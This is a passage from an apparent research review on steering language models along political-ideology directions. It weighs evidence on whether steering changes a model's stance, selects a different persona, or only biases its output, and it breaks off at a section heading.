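They also added two vectors at once in Qwen, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In 64 pairs, both traits remained strong. In 67 pairs, one trait remained strong while the other fell more than 20 points below its level when steered alone. In the remaining 40, both traits fell by that much. All 40 of those pairs combined two steerable traits, and none included a natural trait.

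Steering with an ideology direction that mixes several components is similar to adding a pair of vectors, because it adds all the components together. Zeng and colleagues' results with pairs suggest that one component can hide another, so a vector may contain a bluntness component even if the steered text shows no bluntness. But they added both vectors at full strength and had no control with random vectors of the same size, so some pairs may have failed just because the combined vector was too large.

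### Measuring how far two directions overlap

To measure the overlap that the trait reading requires, let v be the ideology direction and t the trait direction, both of length one. Their cosine is v · t, and v splits into two parts:

v = (v · t)t + r

The first part lies along the trait, and r is perpendicular to it. Suppose the cosine between v and t is 0.3. Steering with v at strength 10 then moves the activation 3 units along the trait. Suppose this makes essays 2 points more conservative, while steering with t alone at strength 3 makes them 0.5 points more conservative. If the effects add up, the trait accounts for about a quarter of the shift, and steering with r alone should produce the other 1.5 points.

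A component that has only a small overlap with a steering vector can still account for much of the vector's effect. Gao and colleagues found an answer-letter effect, and the component that produced nearly all of it had a cosine of only 0.39 with the full vector.

It is also hard to say what counts as a large cosine. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) built 385 trait directions in Qwen 2.5-7B. Many pairs of these directions must have sizeable cosines, because a single direction accounts for 36.6% of the variation among them. The average cosine between pairs is only 0.003 because positive and negative values cancel out. If the directions have similar lengths, the typical cosine (the root mean square) must be at least about 0.36 in size. An ideology direction with a cosine of 0.3 to some trait would therefore be no more closely related to it than many traits are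 to each other, even though 0.3 is far above chance for two random vectors.

The comparison also has to use the layer where the steering happens. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the same two attributes can be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Both vectors also need to be stable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures stability by comparing the vector with the difference that each individual example produces. If these differences point in many directions, neither their average nor its cosine with another vector provides much information about any one example.

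#### Removing the shared part

Removing the trait component from v tests that component's effect more directly than a cosine does. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) shows that this can work well for style. A vector meant to make Gemma explain things by analogy also had a component, about 10% of its length, that pushed the model toward the word "Imagine". At high strength, the model got stuck in a loop. After the researchers removed that component, the vector still produced analogies but no longer caused the loop.

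Removing a trait component can also damage a steering vector. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that making all the Big Five directions perpendicular to each other substantially weakened their effects. It ultimately separated only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5, on the view that some traits share structure the model needs to respond sensibly. So if an ideology vector loses its political effect when a trait component is removed, the trait may have caused the effect, or the removal may have damaged the vector. Removing an equally large component unrelated to the trait for comparison, and restoring the vector's original length in both cases, would help distinguish these explanations.

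Removing the trait from v does not keep it out of the model, because it can re-enter later, as register apparently did in the experiments by Adarsh and colleagues. A method from Lu and colleagues might help. It stops activations from falling below a set level along the Assistant Axis, at several layers and every token. This cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without reducing the models' measured abilities. The same method could hold a trait near its normal level while an ideology vector is applied.

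#### When geometry misleads

Even a high cosine doesn't show that one trait causes the other. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable" and 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless", and attributes both to stereotypes in the training text. A conservative direction might overlap with "stern" for the same reason, even if sternness has no effect on the model's answers about tax.

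Nearly perpendicular vectors can also have similar effects, because later layers may turn different inputs into the same output. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found that a vector built from one set of problems still worked on another set, even though it didn't align with the vector built from that set. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors that improved Llama's reasoning produced similar shifts at the final layer, and this held for almost every layer where the researchers added them. But when they trained three mutually perpendicular vectors at one layer, the second performed worse than the first, and the third worse still.

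Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a general argument that behaviour alone can't reveal which direction a model uses. If part of a steering vector has no effect on the output, a researcher can add any amount of that part and get a vector that points in a different direction but works equally well. The argument holds for small steering vectors, where the output changes roughly in proportion to the vector.

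Their experiments are less convincing. They built two vectors for each of five traits, each by a different method, and the two vectors in each pair had nearly equal effects despite cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32. Reversing a vector that works should roughly reverse its effect, so if two vectors point in largely opposite directions and still give the same result, the most likely explanation is that neither had much effect.

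It is therefore best to measure overlap both between the vectors themselves and between the changes they cause near the final layer. If an ideology vector and a bluntness vector are perpendicular but cause similar changes near the final layer, the ideology vector may still be steering the model along a personality or style trait. However, the changes could also be similar only because both vectors make the same words more likely.

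#### What researchers have measured for politics

No published study appears to have compared an ideology steering vector with a set of persona vectors, or removed the part they share and scored what remained. Tam compared the partisan direction with features that represent policy or register, not personality traits.

The closest evidence comes from Kozlowski and colleagues, who measured the cosine between a liberal–conservative axis and 32 others, including soft–hard and feminine–masculine. With no persona in the prompt, the liberal–conservative axis was nearly perpendicular to "strong", "successful" and "wise". When the prompt included a partisan persona, that persona's side of the axis had cosines of 0.37 to 0.46 with those three words. "Hard" had a cosine of 0.39 with "conservative" under the conservative persona, but only 0.08 under the liberal one.

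These axes come from pairs of words, so they may differ from directions built from lawmakers or tweets. But if steering vectors behave the same way, no single number can describe the overlap between ideology and a trait. The overlap might be almost zero in the unsteered Assistant and then grow as steering made the model write more like a partisan. In that case, the trait change would be a result of the political shift rather than its cause.

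## Steering as a change of position that later reasoning uses

A person who comes to favour lower taxes will say so when asked, and will also judge budgets differently and find different arguments convincing. The demanding version of the stance-change reading predicts that a steered model will likewise reason from its new position, even in tasks that the steering did not target. A model that only gives different opinions when asked for them would not meet this standard.

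In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured a similar standard for facts. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They then set tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the model, for example by having another model argue against the fact over four turns.

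The results depended on the method used to introduce the false fact. After training on 40,000 invented documents, the model often used the fact and defended it. After edits to individual associations in its weights, the model rarely applied the fact elsewhere. When the fact appeared in a persuasive prompt, the model used it in the indirect tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) likewise found that a model could reason from a false fact in its prompt nearly as often as a model trained on that fact, though it abandoned the fact more easily when challenged.

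A model can use a claim in other tasks while only going along with it, just as an actor playing a conservative would carry conservative views into a budget exercise. Use in other tasks is necessary for the stance-change reading, but it doesn't rule out a different persona. It is most useful for distinguishing a stance change or a different persona from output bias.

### An edit that later steps use

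Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) give the clearest case of a model computing from an edited value in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. Every step of their task has exactly one correct result, so they could work out what the model should write if it used the edit.

The task is a walk through eight states, each with a visible part that has four possible values and a hidden bit. The prompt gives a starting state and a list of moves. A tally of the moves is enough to find the visible part, but the hidden bit also depends on their order, so the model has to track the walk step by step. The task has two versions, based on the mathematical groups Q8 and D8, which update the hidden bit by different rules. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write down the full state, including the hidden bit, after every move.

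They then edited the residual stream at layer 12, at the token where the model had just written the hidden bit. As in ordinary steering, they computed the difference between two average activations, here one for each value of the bit. They added only the part of this difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace. The written token stayed the same, so the text could still show a 1 while the edited activation represented a 0.

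If s is the written state, s̃ the edited state and m the next move, a model that uses the edit should next write the hidden bit of m(s̃) instead of the hidden bit of m(s). The model wrote the bit for m(s̃) on 80% of test items in Q8 and 91% in D8. With edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or in directions outside the chosen subspace, it did so about 2% of the time.

This could still happen if the edit simply made one value of the bit likelier in the output. To rule that out, the researchers kept the edited state fixed and swapped the next move. Suppose the model has written a 1 and the edit changes it to a 0. Some moves keep the bit and others flip it, so the possible explanations predict different outputs:

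| Next move | Model uses the written 1 | Model uses the edited 0 | Edit only pushes the output toward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the bit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips the bit | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model output the bit that fitted the actual move more often than the bit that fitted the alternative move, by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8, so it was applying the move to the edited value. In another control, the researchers inserted an activation from a real example in which the walk had continued to the opposite bit. The model's output fitted the current move on 80% of items in Q8 and 90% in D8, so the model was mostly not copying a stored continuation.

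The same edit worked in Mistral-7B, with 93% and 94% agreement. It also had lasting effects when Qwen wrote its own trace instead of receiving a correct one. Among traces that were correct up to the edit, the final answer matched the edited walk 72% of the time in Q8 and 85% in D8.

However, the edit worked only in models trained to write the intermediate states. The original Qwen model, and a version trained on the same walks with only the final answers, stayed at chance. A probe could read the current bit perfectly in all three models, because the bit was the token they had just processed. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that later computation uses the information at that location. The same limit applies to the probes that predict party or voting record.

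### How large a push steering needs

Shih and colleagues also steered the Q8 model with a function vector, an average of the outputs of selected attention heads while a model performs a task. This produced the intended next state on 64% of held-out examples, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the subspace that held the hidden bit. The two edits therefore had similar effects even though they made different changes at the layer where the researchers added them.

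One experiment tested whether ordinary steering recreates a state that the model reaches naturally. It used function vectors for two tasks, changing verbs to the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained ten examples with their answers shuffled, so "dog" might be paired with "gato" ("cat"). Steering had to restore the correct answer to a new question.

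If the vector recreates the natural state, copying the activation from a prompt with correct examples should work too, and the vector should work even when its magnitude is no greater than that of the natural difference between the two prompts' activations. The table shows how much each change favoured the correct answer over an alternative, as a percentage of the effect of copying the natural activations at every later layer.

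| Change at the final token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation copied at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector at its usual size | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector at the natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |

At their usual size, the steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Llama, other vectors of the same length did little or pushed the wrong way, so size alone did not explain the effect. In Qwen, three other structured vectors of the same length worked at least as well as the intended one. Two came from the natural change for the same task, and one was a steering vector for a different task.

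These ratios are probably not typical of steering. The researchers chose settings where steering worked well and tested one layer in each model. They added the vectors at blocks 7 and 8, but built them from attention heads in layers 13 to 18. The prompts may barely differ at the final token that early, which would make the natural difference tiny and useless to copy. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, multiplied average differences by only about 0.5 to 5 and still steered many tasks successfully. For example, Llama 3.1 8B named the correct capital city 88% of the time when steered at layer 4. Nadaf compared prompts with and without examples, which probably gives a larger natural difference.

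The average can also understate the natural size, because much of the difference cancels out when individual examples differ in conflicting directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that for the behaviours that were hardest to steer, individual differences were on average more than four times as long as the steering vector. Multiplying such a vector by four would therefore only make it about as long as a typical difference between two examples.

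Gurgurov and colleagues steered by 25 standard deviations, which must be far outside the normal range. But Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, added or subtracted the average difference in activations between liberal and conservative answers without scaling it up. Gemma 2 9B's probability of a liberal answer then ranged from 45% to nearly 100%, depending on the layer and the sign. So a political vector can work without being unnaturally large, though a natural size doesn't show that the model reasons from a new position.

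### The case for output bias

The output-bias reading is attractive because it assumes little. An edit can change an answer directly at the output or by changing what later layers compute, and those layers don't have to treat the edited value as the model's position in either case. Late-layer steering failed in Kim and colleagues' essay experiments, which suggests that later layers have to process the vector, but they could still be turning it into partisan phrases without representing any position.

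Some of the function-vector results fit this picture. Shih and colleagues assigned the correct answers to arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed both assignments on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. The effect of steering did not switch with the labels, and part of it stayed with the same literal label. A vector for conservative positions should instead favour "agree" or "disagree" depending on the statement.

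They also added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again later. In all fourteen cases, the task-specific effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, at blocks 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama. If the vector had quickly put the model into a new state, that state should have survived an earlier subtraction. The political experiments add the vector at every token, so they can't show whether any new position would remain after the vector is removed.

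Changing only the output can also look like a change in political judgement. In *Ideology as a Problem*, Xia, Tang and Li (2026) had two models label tweets as left, centre or right. At first, Qwen2.5-7B labelled almost everything as left. Without changing either model, the researchers used 20% of the labelled tweets to train a small correction to its three final scores. Accuracy rose from 45% to 66% in Qwen and from 47% to 67% in Llama 3 8B. The label for "Stronger border control is the only way to restore order" changed from left to right.

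The labels alone do not show that the model's understanding of politics changed. But the correction adjusted each score using political information in the model's activations, so it was more than a fixed bias toward one label. The task also concerned other people's tweets, not the model's own position.

The simplest version of output bias, in which the vector points directly at the words it makes more likely, has more evidence against it. Nadaf compared function vectors with the stored vectors for output tokens. Even when steering was more than 90% accurate, the closest tokens were mostly meaningless fragments, and on average no more than 3.5% of the top 50 matched any correct answer. The vectors also tended to work best in early layers, where many later layers could still process their effects. If political vectors behave the same way, their effect on vocabulary must be indirect.

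### Transfer to other political tasks

None of the experiments by Shih and colleagues involved politics, and political reasoning has no known update rule like the one in their walk, where a state and a move determine the next state. A position on immigration doesn't determine a position on tax, since some people favour both open borders and low taxes. Researchers can say which answers are typical of a liberal or a conservative, but they can't calculate what a steered model ought to conclude.

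Huang and Qi (2026) ran the closest political test of whether later computation uses a shifted representation, in *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning*. They compared models that write out their reasoning with versions that first take five reasoning steps as internal vectors instead of words. Steering moved an internal measure of political stance by a similar amount in both kinds of model. But in the models that reasoned internally, the probability of stance words shifted only 1% as much as in the models that wrote out their reasoning for Llama 3.1 8B, and 5% as much for Llama 2 7B.

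So a vector can change the model's apparent stance without much affecting what the model writes next. These models are unusual, though, because the researchers had trained them on a logic dataset, and the two kinds differed in their weights as well as in how they reasoned. Steering was also fairly weak with written reasoning, producing the target political stance in only 14% of Llama 3.1's responses and 25% of Llama 2's.

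Results from ordinary chat models are more mixed. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, built vectors with Kim and colleagues' lawmaker method and tested them on three tasks other than essays. In one task, the model judged whether a statement leaned liberal or conservative. GPT-4o-mini wrote the 240 statements for this task in the names of 40 lawmakers, on subjects such as abortion and military aid to Ukraine.

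Steering Llama 2 7B to the left made it call most of the statements conservative, and steering it to the right made it call most of them liberal. We would expect this if its own position had moved, because a statement near the centre looks liberal from the right. A simple bias toward conservative vocabulary would not easily explain the result. Qwen2.5 7B mostly behaved the same way, but Llama 3.1 8B did the opposite in four of five settings. Zhang reports correlations as strong as 0.99, but each one uses only seven average labels, so it provides little evidence about the size of the effect.

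In another task, the models predicted whether a liberal voter and a conservative voter would choose Joe Biden or Donald Trump. For the liberal voter, all three models overwhelmingly chose Biden at every steering strength. For the conservative voter, steering barely changed Qwen's predictions and shifted those of the two Llama models in opposite directions. Zhang concludes that voting may depend on a different part of the model's political representation.

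The voting prompts are a weak test of the model's own stance because they describe a voter and then ask about "the person". A model that had become conservative should still know that liberals tended to prefer Biden, so its answers about a liberal should stay the same whether steering changed its stance or selected a new speaker.

The results for the two Llama models are more informative when we put the two tasks together:

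| Effect of steering right | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Label for the statements | More often liberal | Mostly more often conservative |
| Predicted vote of a conservative | More often Biden | More often Trump |

A move to the right could explain why Llama 2 labeled more statements as liberal, but not why it predicted that a conservative would vote for Biden. Output bias explains both results if the vector made names for the liberal side more likely in Llama 2 and names for the conservative side more likely in Llama 3.1. Either effect is plausible because the vector was built from politicians, who talk about their opponents as well as themselves. This explanation is speculative, but it needs fewer assumptions than a change of position that has the expected effect in one task and the opposite effect in the other.

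Zhang's last task was to rewrite the statements in neutral language. GPT-5 rated Llama 2's versions as left-leaning when the model was steered left and right-leaning when it was steered right. In one leftward example, the supposedly neutral version of a statement on transgender rights referred to "systemic oppression and discrimination". Steering may have changed what the model treats as neutral, but it could also have just added partisan vocabulary, as it can in an essay. The judging task is better evidence of transfer because the model has to evaluate a text instead of producing one.

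### When a model refuses the new position

Kabir compared steering with prompting in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 126 two-choice questions on 12 topics. In the prompting experiments, the models answered as themselves, as a liberal or as a conservative, with or without arguments for one side. An instruction to be conservative changed their answers more than conservative arguments did. Gemma usually complied, while Llama often refused, especially on contentious social issues. Steering toward conservatism also made Gemma's answers more conservative, while it mostly made Llama refuse more often.

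Kabir attributes Llama's refusals to missing political representations and calls this a lack of ideological depth. Gemma had about 7.3 times as many active sparse autoencoder features per statement as Llama. When Kabir set 71 of Gemma's political features to zero, its refusals rose sharply on most topics.

The evidence for a missing ability is weak. The 7.3 figure includes every feature that was active on a political statement, political or not. The two autoencoders were also trained on different texts, and Llama's was trained on the base model instead of the chat model. Kabir did not compare removing the 71 features with removing 71 unrelated ones, so Gemma may have refused because the edit damaged the model more generally.

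Llama's behaviour elsewhere also counts against this explanation. When Gurgurov and colleagues steered the same model family to the right in English, it gave valid answers to the whole questionnaire and moved in the intended direction. Models also don't generally refuse when they fail to adopt an ideology. Debevc and colleagues found that models playing an authoritarian left-winger often gave libertarian answers to social questions, but a strict search found refusal phrases in only 0.05% of those answers.

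Llama's refusals are useful evidence about which persona is speaking. A conservative persona, or an Assistant that had adopted a conservative position, would have little reason to decline a question about abortion. A cautious Assistant might well decline if the vector pushed it toward a controversial answer. When Llama refused, steering probably disturbed the Assistant's answer without giving the Assistant a new position or replacing it with another persona.

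### One position or several

A general change in stance should affect several topics at once. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons responsible for such changes, where a neuron is a unit in the part of each layer that processes each token position separately. For each of six topics, including crime, immigration and science, they fine-tuned a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each of four models, then selected the neurons whose activity differed most between the two versions.

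The researchers called the neurons selected for all six topics general political neurons. These made up about 4.35% of the total, and those left over for a single topic made up about 0.65%. The two figures add up to the 5% cut-off that the researchers chose, so they don't measure how much of a model is political. But nearly nine in ten of the neurons selected for one topic were also selected for the other five.

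To test what these neurons do, the researchers copied their activity from a right-leaning version of the model into the original while it wrote. Copying the general neurons in Llama 3.1 8B moved its answers to the right on all the topics. Copying the neurons for one topic mainly moved the answers on that topic. This method used activity that a closely related model had produced naturally, unlike steering with an oversized vector.

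The general neurons also seem to help a change spread between topics. When the researchers froze them during right-leaning fine-tuning, the average spillover score in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.63 to 0.42. Most of the spillover remained, so other parts of the model must contribute too.

However, the prompts instructed the model to give a response "reflecting a leaning perspective", without specifying left or right, rather than its ordinary opinion, so the copied neurons may only have determined which way the response leaned. Most of the neurons were also in the top layers, where they could affect wording fairly directly. Nadeem and colleagues, by contrast, found the strongest ideological signal in the middle layers and thought that very late layers mainly affected fluency.

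Copying the general neurons moved the model's answers on all the topics together, which a stance covering many issues would explain. A switch to a different persona would also explain it, because a typical American conservative in the training text has recognisable opinions on crime, immigration and science. Output bias could produce the same pattern if right-leaning answers to different questions share a vocabulary.

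The topic-specific neurons are harder to explain as selecting a different speaker, because a new speaker should also bring different opinions on other subjects. Someone who changes position on immigration can keep their other views. Shifts limited to one topic are therefore better evidence for a change in stance than shifts across many topics, unless these neurons mostly control each topic's vocabulary.

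## Whether a model has a stance apart from the persona it is voicing

The stance-change and speaker-selection readings both depend on the assumption that a position can be separated from the speaker who holds it. This makes sense for a person, who exists before forming any view on immigration, but is less clear for a language model. If an unsteered chat model favours a path to citizenship, that may just be the Assistant persona's position, with no further position in the network behind it. "The model's stance" would then just mean the Assistant's stance. And if a persona is mostly a bundle of positions, tastes and manners, changing one position differs from changing the whole persona only in how much of the bundle changes.

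Alternatively, the network may have positions of its own that persist whichever character it writes. If so, some trace of them should remain when the persona changes, and several recent experiments offer evidence on whether it does.

### A preference direction that personas share

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied how models represent their preferences. They offered Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a short story, and recorded which one the model chose to do. They used these choices to estimate a preference score for each of 6,000 tasks, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the activations at the end of the request. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

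The prompts for this probe named no persona, so the preferences were the Assistant's. The researchers then gave Gemma six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist called Damien Kross, and measured each one's preferences separately. For all six, the probe predicted the persona's choices better than the Assistant's own scores did, which should not happen if the probe had learned only what the Assistant likes. The sadist's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's and at 0.24 with the probe's predictions. The second correlation is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation, but it has the right sign.

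The same vector also controlled the personas' choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from those describing the other, at up to 6% of the activations' normal size. Averaged over the six personas, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.05 at the most negative strength to about 0.95 at the most positive. Even the sadist persona chose a harmless task over a harmful one when steered toward the harmless one, so the vector was not simply making the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

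Gemma seems to represent an option's attractiveness in a common way across personas, with the persona determining which options are attractive. The personas share this mechanism without sharing a stance, because it favours no option until a persona is active. Results on open-ended questions were similar. Steering with the vector made the sadist's answers more evil, raising their score from 3.1 to 4.9 on a judge's scale, but left the Assistant's answers at the bottom of the scale.

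However, the swing from 0.05 to 0.95 is weak evidence of how firmly a model holds political views, because Gilg and colleagues steered the descriptions of two options, whereas political experiments usually steer the text that the model is writing. They also found that about 98% of Gemma's choices stayed the same when they removed the vector's direction from its activations, so the vector is not the only basis for those choices.

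#### Democrats and Republicans

In one test, Gilg and colleagues turned opinion-survey questions into first-person political claims and presented each claim as the model's own answer. They told the model it was either a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican, then scored the claims with the preference probe. In Qwen, the difference between the scores for the two parties' claims clearly changed sign when the persona changed. In Gemma, the difference was large under the Democratic prompt and close to zero under the Republican one.

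We would expect Qwen's result if political preferences belong entirely to the persona. Gemma's weaker response as a Republican could mean that some of the Assistant's preferences remained active while it voiced that persona, or that Gemma represents a Republican's preferences less clearly. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

A probe could get such results from the text alone, so as a check the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that summarises a passage as a vector and has no persona to voice. When Gemma's persona changed from the Assistant to the sadist, the preference probe switched from favouring harmless answers to favouring harmful ones, but the encoder's probe did not. This is good evidence that the preference probe uses more than the wording.

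The encoder compared better with the preference probe on politics, where it separated the two sides' claims about as well. Its scores for true and false statements also reversed when the prompt included an instruction to lie. An encoder might therefore register the match between "You are a conservative Republican" and a claim about limited government without representing any preference. This makes the political sign flip weaker evidence of a changed preference than the sign flip under the sadist persona.

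The vector also did not steer Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, its strongest effect on the probability of choosing a task was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, and much larger steering strengths barely increased the effect. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen may be harder to steer because its architecture sends each token through only some parts of the network. So there is almost no evidence that the direction affects choices in Qwen, the model with the clean political result.

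#### Looking for a preference underneath

Gilg and colleagues used the errors of their probes to test whether one underlying agent's preferences show through every persona. They trained a probe on one persona, applied it to another, and statistically removed the second persona's preferences from the predictions. What remained had an average correlation of 0.67 with the preferences of the persona the probe was trained on, and a correlation of 0.29 with the Assistant's. The Assistant did not stand out from the other characters, since the mathematician's preferences fitted the errors slightly better.

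The researchers found no clear attractor that is independent of the persona. Their test is most likely to detect an underlying agent that resembles the Assistant or one of the other characters, and could easily miss one with quite different preferences. It also covers only prompted personas in one model. In the coin-flip experiment by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Claude favoured the Assistant's preferred outcome even while writing as the user, which suggests that some leakage into other personas does occur.

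Personas trained into a model may be more separate from the Assistant than prompted ones. When Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, the Assistant's probe no longer predicted the model's preferences (a correlation of −0.10), and a probe for the trained sadist failed equally on the Assistant. But in Llama 3.1 8B, a probe from the ordinary chat model still worked on eleven characters that other researchers had trained into the weights. Activation steering does not change the weights, so the prompted personas are probably the better comparison.

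### Truth that changes with the role

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a model's representation of what is true depends on the role it is playing, as we would expect its tastes to. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell correct from incorrect answers to simple yes/no questions. Some training examples came from an "opposite day" game in which the user asks for wrong answers, so that the probe would track truth rather than the answer the model was supposed to give.

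They then replayed existing conversations to the model as if it had taken part. In one, a chatbot discussed whether it was conscious. In another, it praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. By the end of each conversation, the probe scored incorrect answers on that topic as more factual than correct ones. Gemma's accuracy fell from 78% to zero on questions about the chakra conversation, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

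These changes can reverse quickly. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the representation of the same claims flipped back and forth as each side spoke. A story about a model becoming conscious, which was more clearly fiction, had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the changes reflect a role the model is playing rather than a change in its beliefs. The argument script is the best evidence for this, because a belief would not normally reverse with every turn. But the study covered only a few conversations. The probe also read activations after the answer was already in the text, so the representation may not have caused the answers.

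They also found that the effect of steering can reverse. A vector that pushed the model toward "yes" in an empty conversation pushed it toward "no" after the chakra conversation, but still pushed it toward "yes" after the conversation about consciousness. Researchers usually build ideology vectors from short prompts, so they can't assume that the vectors will have the same effect late in a long conversation, especially if the model has taken on a role.

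Kozlowski and colleagues found that political and moral judgements depend on the persona in a similar way. They trained probes to tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, using uncontroversial examples such as calling in sick honestly or dishonestly. They then applied the same probes to 300 contested actions on subjects such as abortion, gun ownership and labour unions. For actions that conservatives would be expected to defend, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3–21% when Llama 3.1 8B had a liberal persona and 67–97% when it had a conservative one, depending on the type of probe.

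With no persona in the prompt, the probes classified most of the liberal claims as true and most of the liberal actions as acceptable, and the model's own answers leaned liberal too. We would expect this if the Assistant is one more persona with its own leanings. We would also expect it if the network itself has a liberal stance, but then part of that stance should remain under a conservative prompt.

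One possible sign that a model has a stance apart from its persona is that Llama rarely denied the reality of climate change, even with a conservative persona. But this could be because the network contains a lot of information about the climate, or because the typical conservative it represents accepts that climate change is happening. In both studies, answers about ordinary facts also mostly stayed the same when the persona changed. What persists across personas therefore looks more like knowledge than a political position.

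### Partisan structure beneath neutral answers

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam gives a different reason to think that something political lies beneath the Assistant persona. Tam also scored the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B along the tweet direction. Across the 84 prompts, the base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the chat model's from −0.01 to 0.39. Five features with recognisable policy content were sometimes active in the base model but inactive in the chat model on every prompt.

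Because steering along the direction can still produce partisan text, Tam concludes that the chat model's neutrality is functional, meaning that it exists in the output but not in the underlying structure. But Tam acknowledges that because the direction came from the chat model, a high score in the base model doesn't necessarily mean that its text is Republican.

The direction Tam found could just be knowledge of partisans rather than a stance behind the persona. Any system that can tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones must represent the difference somehow, and so must a political scientist who doesn't care which party wins. The direction covers the whole range from one party to the other, and a stance would be a particular position within that range. The chat model's average position is slightly Republican, but that mostly reflects the tweets.

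The base model's completions also look like the work of many authors. The model described the conservative Heritage Foundation in the Foundation's own voice, then continued a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union with "We work to ensure that people in prison are treated with dignity". It called both Medicare for All and Donald Trump's environmental record a disaster. If post-training hid a stance, it is hard to tell from these completions which stance it hid.

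Knowledge can still shape an answer without being a stance. Tam points out that even a balanced reply on abortion must begin with either rights or risks and choose which laws to name. If a model consistently made such choices in one party's favour, whatever the wording or persona, that would be evidence that it has a stance despite its neutral tone. The existence of a partisan direction is not evidence of a stance, because the model would need such a direction to write accurate dialogue for both sides.

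### Who or what would hold the stance

Philosophers have asked a more general version of this question, which is what a belief or desire would belong to if a language model had any. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare several answers, and both of them also worked on the preference study. None of the answers was designed for political steering, but each has a different consequence for it:

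| Holder of the stance | What a conservative shift under steering would be |
|---|---|
| The network | No change of stance, because the weights stay the same |
| The conversation | A change in one holder's stance, even if the persona changes too |
| The persona | A change of stance if the persona survives, otherwise a new holder |

#### The network

The best reason to treat the network as the holder of the stance is that its weights persist after a conversation ends and contain the machinery that all the personas use, including any shared preference direction. This view also matches how people talk when they say that a particular model leans left.

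The main objection to saying that the network itself has a stance is that its behavior varies too much across contexts for any coherent set of beliefs to explain. With steering, for example, the same weights can produce an essay for or against same-sex marriage. If a stance has to be consistent across tasks and formats, the network has one only where nearly all its personas agree. Llama's personas might nearly all agree that climate change is real, but they probably don't agree on the right level of immigration.

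#### The conversation

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2026), argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this entity to an online shopping cart. Servers around the world may store and update the cart, but the shopper still deals with one persistent object.

The best argument for this view comes from how a model processes text. Attention heads retrieve information from earlier activations, including information that can't be read from the text itself. In one example Beckmann and Butlin cite, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active before the line began and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. They see this as something like an intention that lasts across several steps.

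They also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the model had come to present itself as conscious. They moved only the stored activations from its earlier replies along the Assistant Axis and left the text unchanged. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials, and the edited model called itself a language model in all ten. So the current persona partly depends on activations from earlier in the conversation, which supports treating the conversation as a single continuing thing.

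Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, objects that these connections are too weak. He argues that only the transcript and the use of similar weights link one step of the model to the next, and that the persisting character is an illusion. But the model also retrieves activations from earlier steps, which answers this objection fairly well. A harder problem is that one conversation can contain incompatible characters. If the conversation is what holds the stance, then in Lampinen and colleagues' scripted argument a single holder changes its mind about consciousness with every turn.

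Chalmers avoids some of these difficulties by using the term "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing something, whether or not it really does. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this standard is too weak, because it would also give ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, a quasi-desire to know more about its user. For political steering, the standard would attribute a quasi-belief to a model that writes a conservative-sounding essay, even if the vector had only made certain phrases more likely. Requiring consistency across tasks would exclude some of these cases.

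#### The persona

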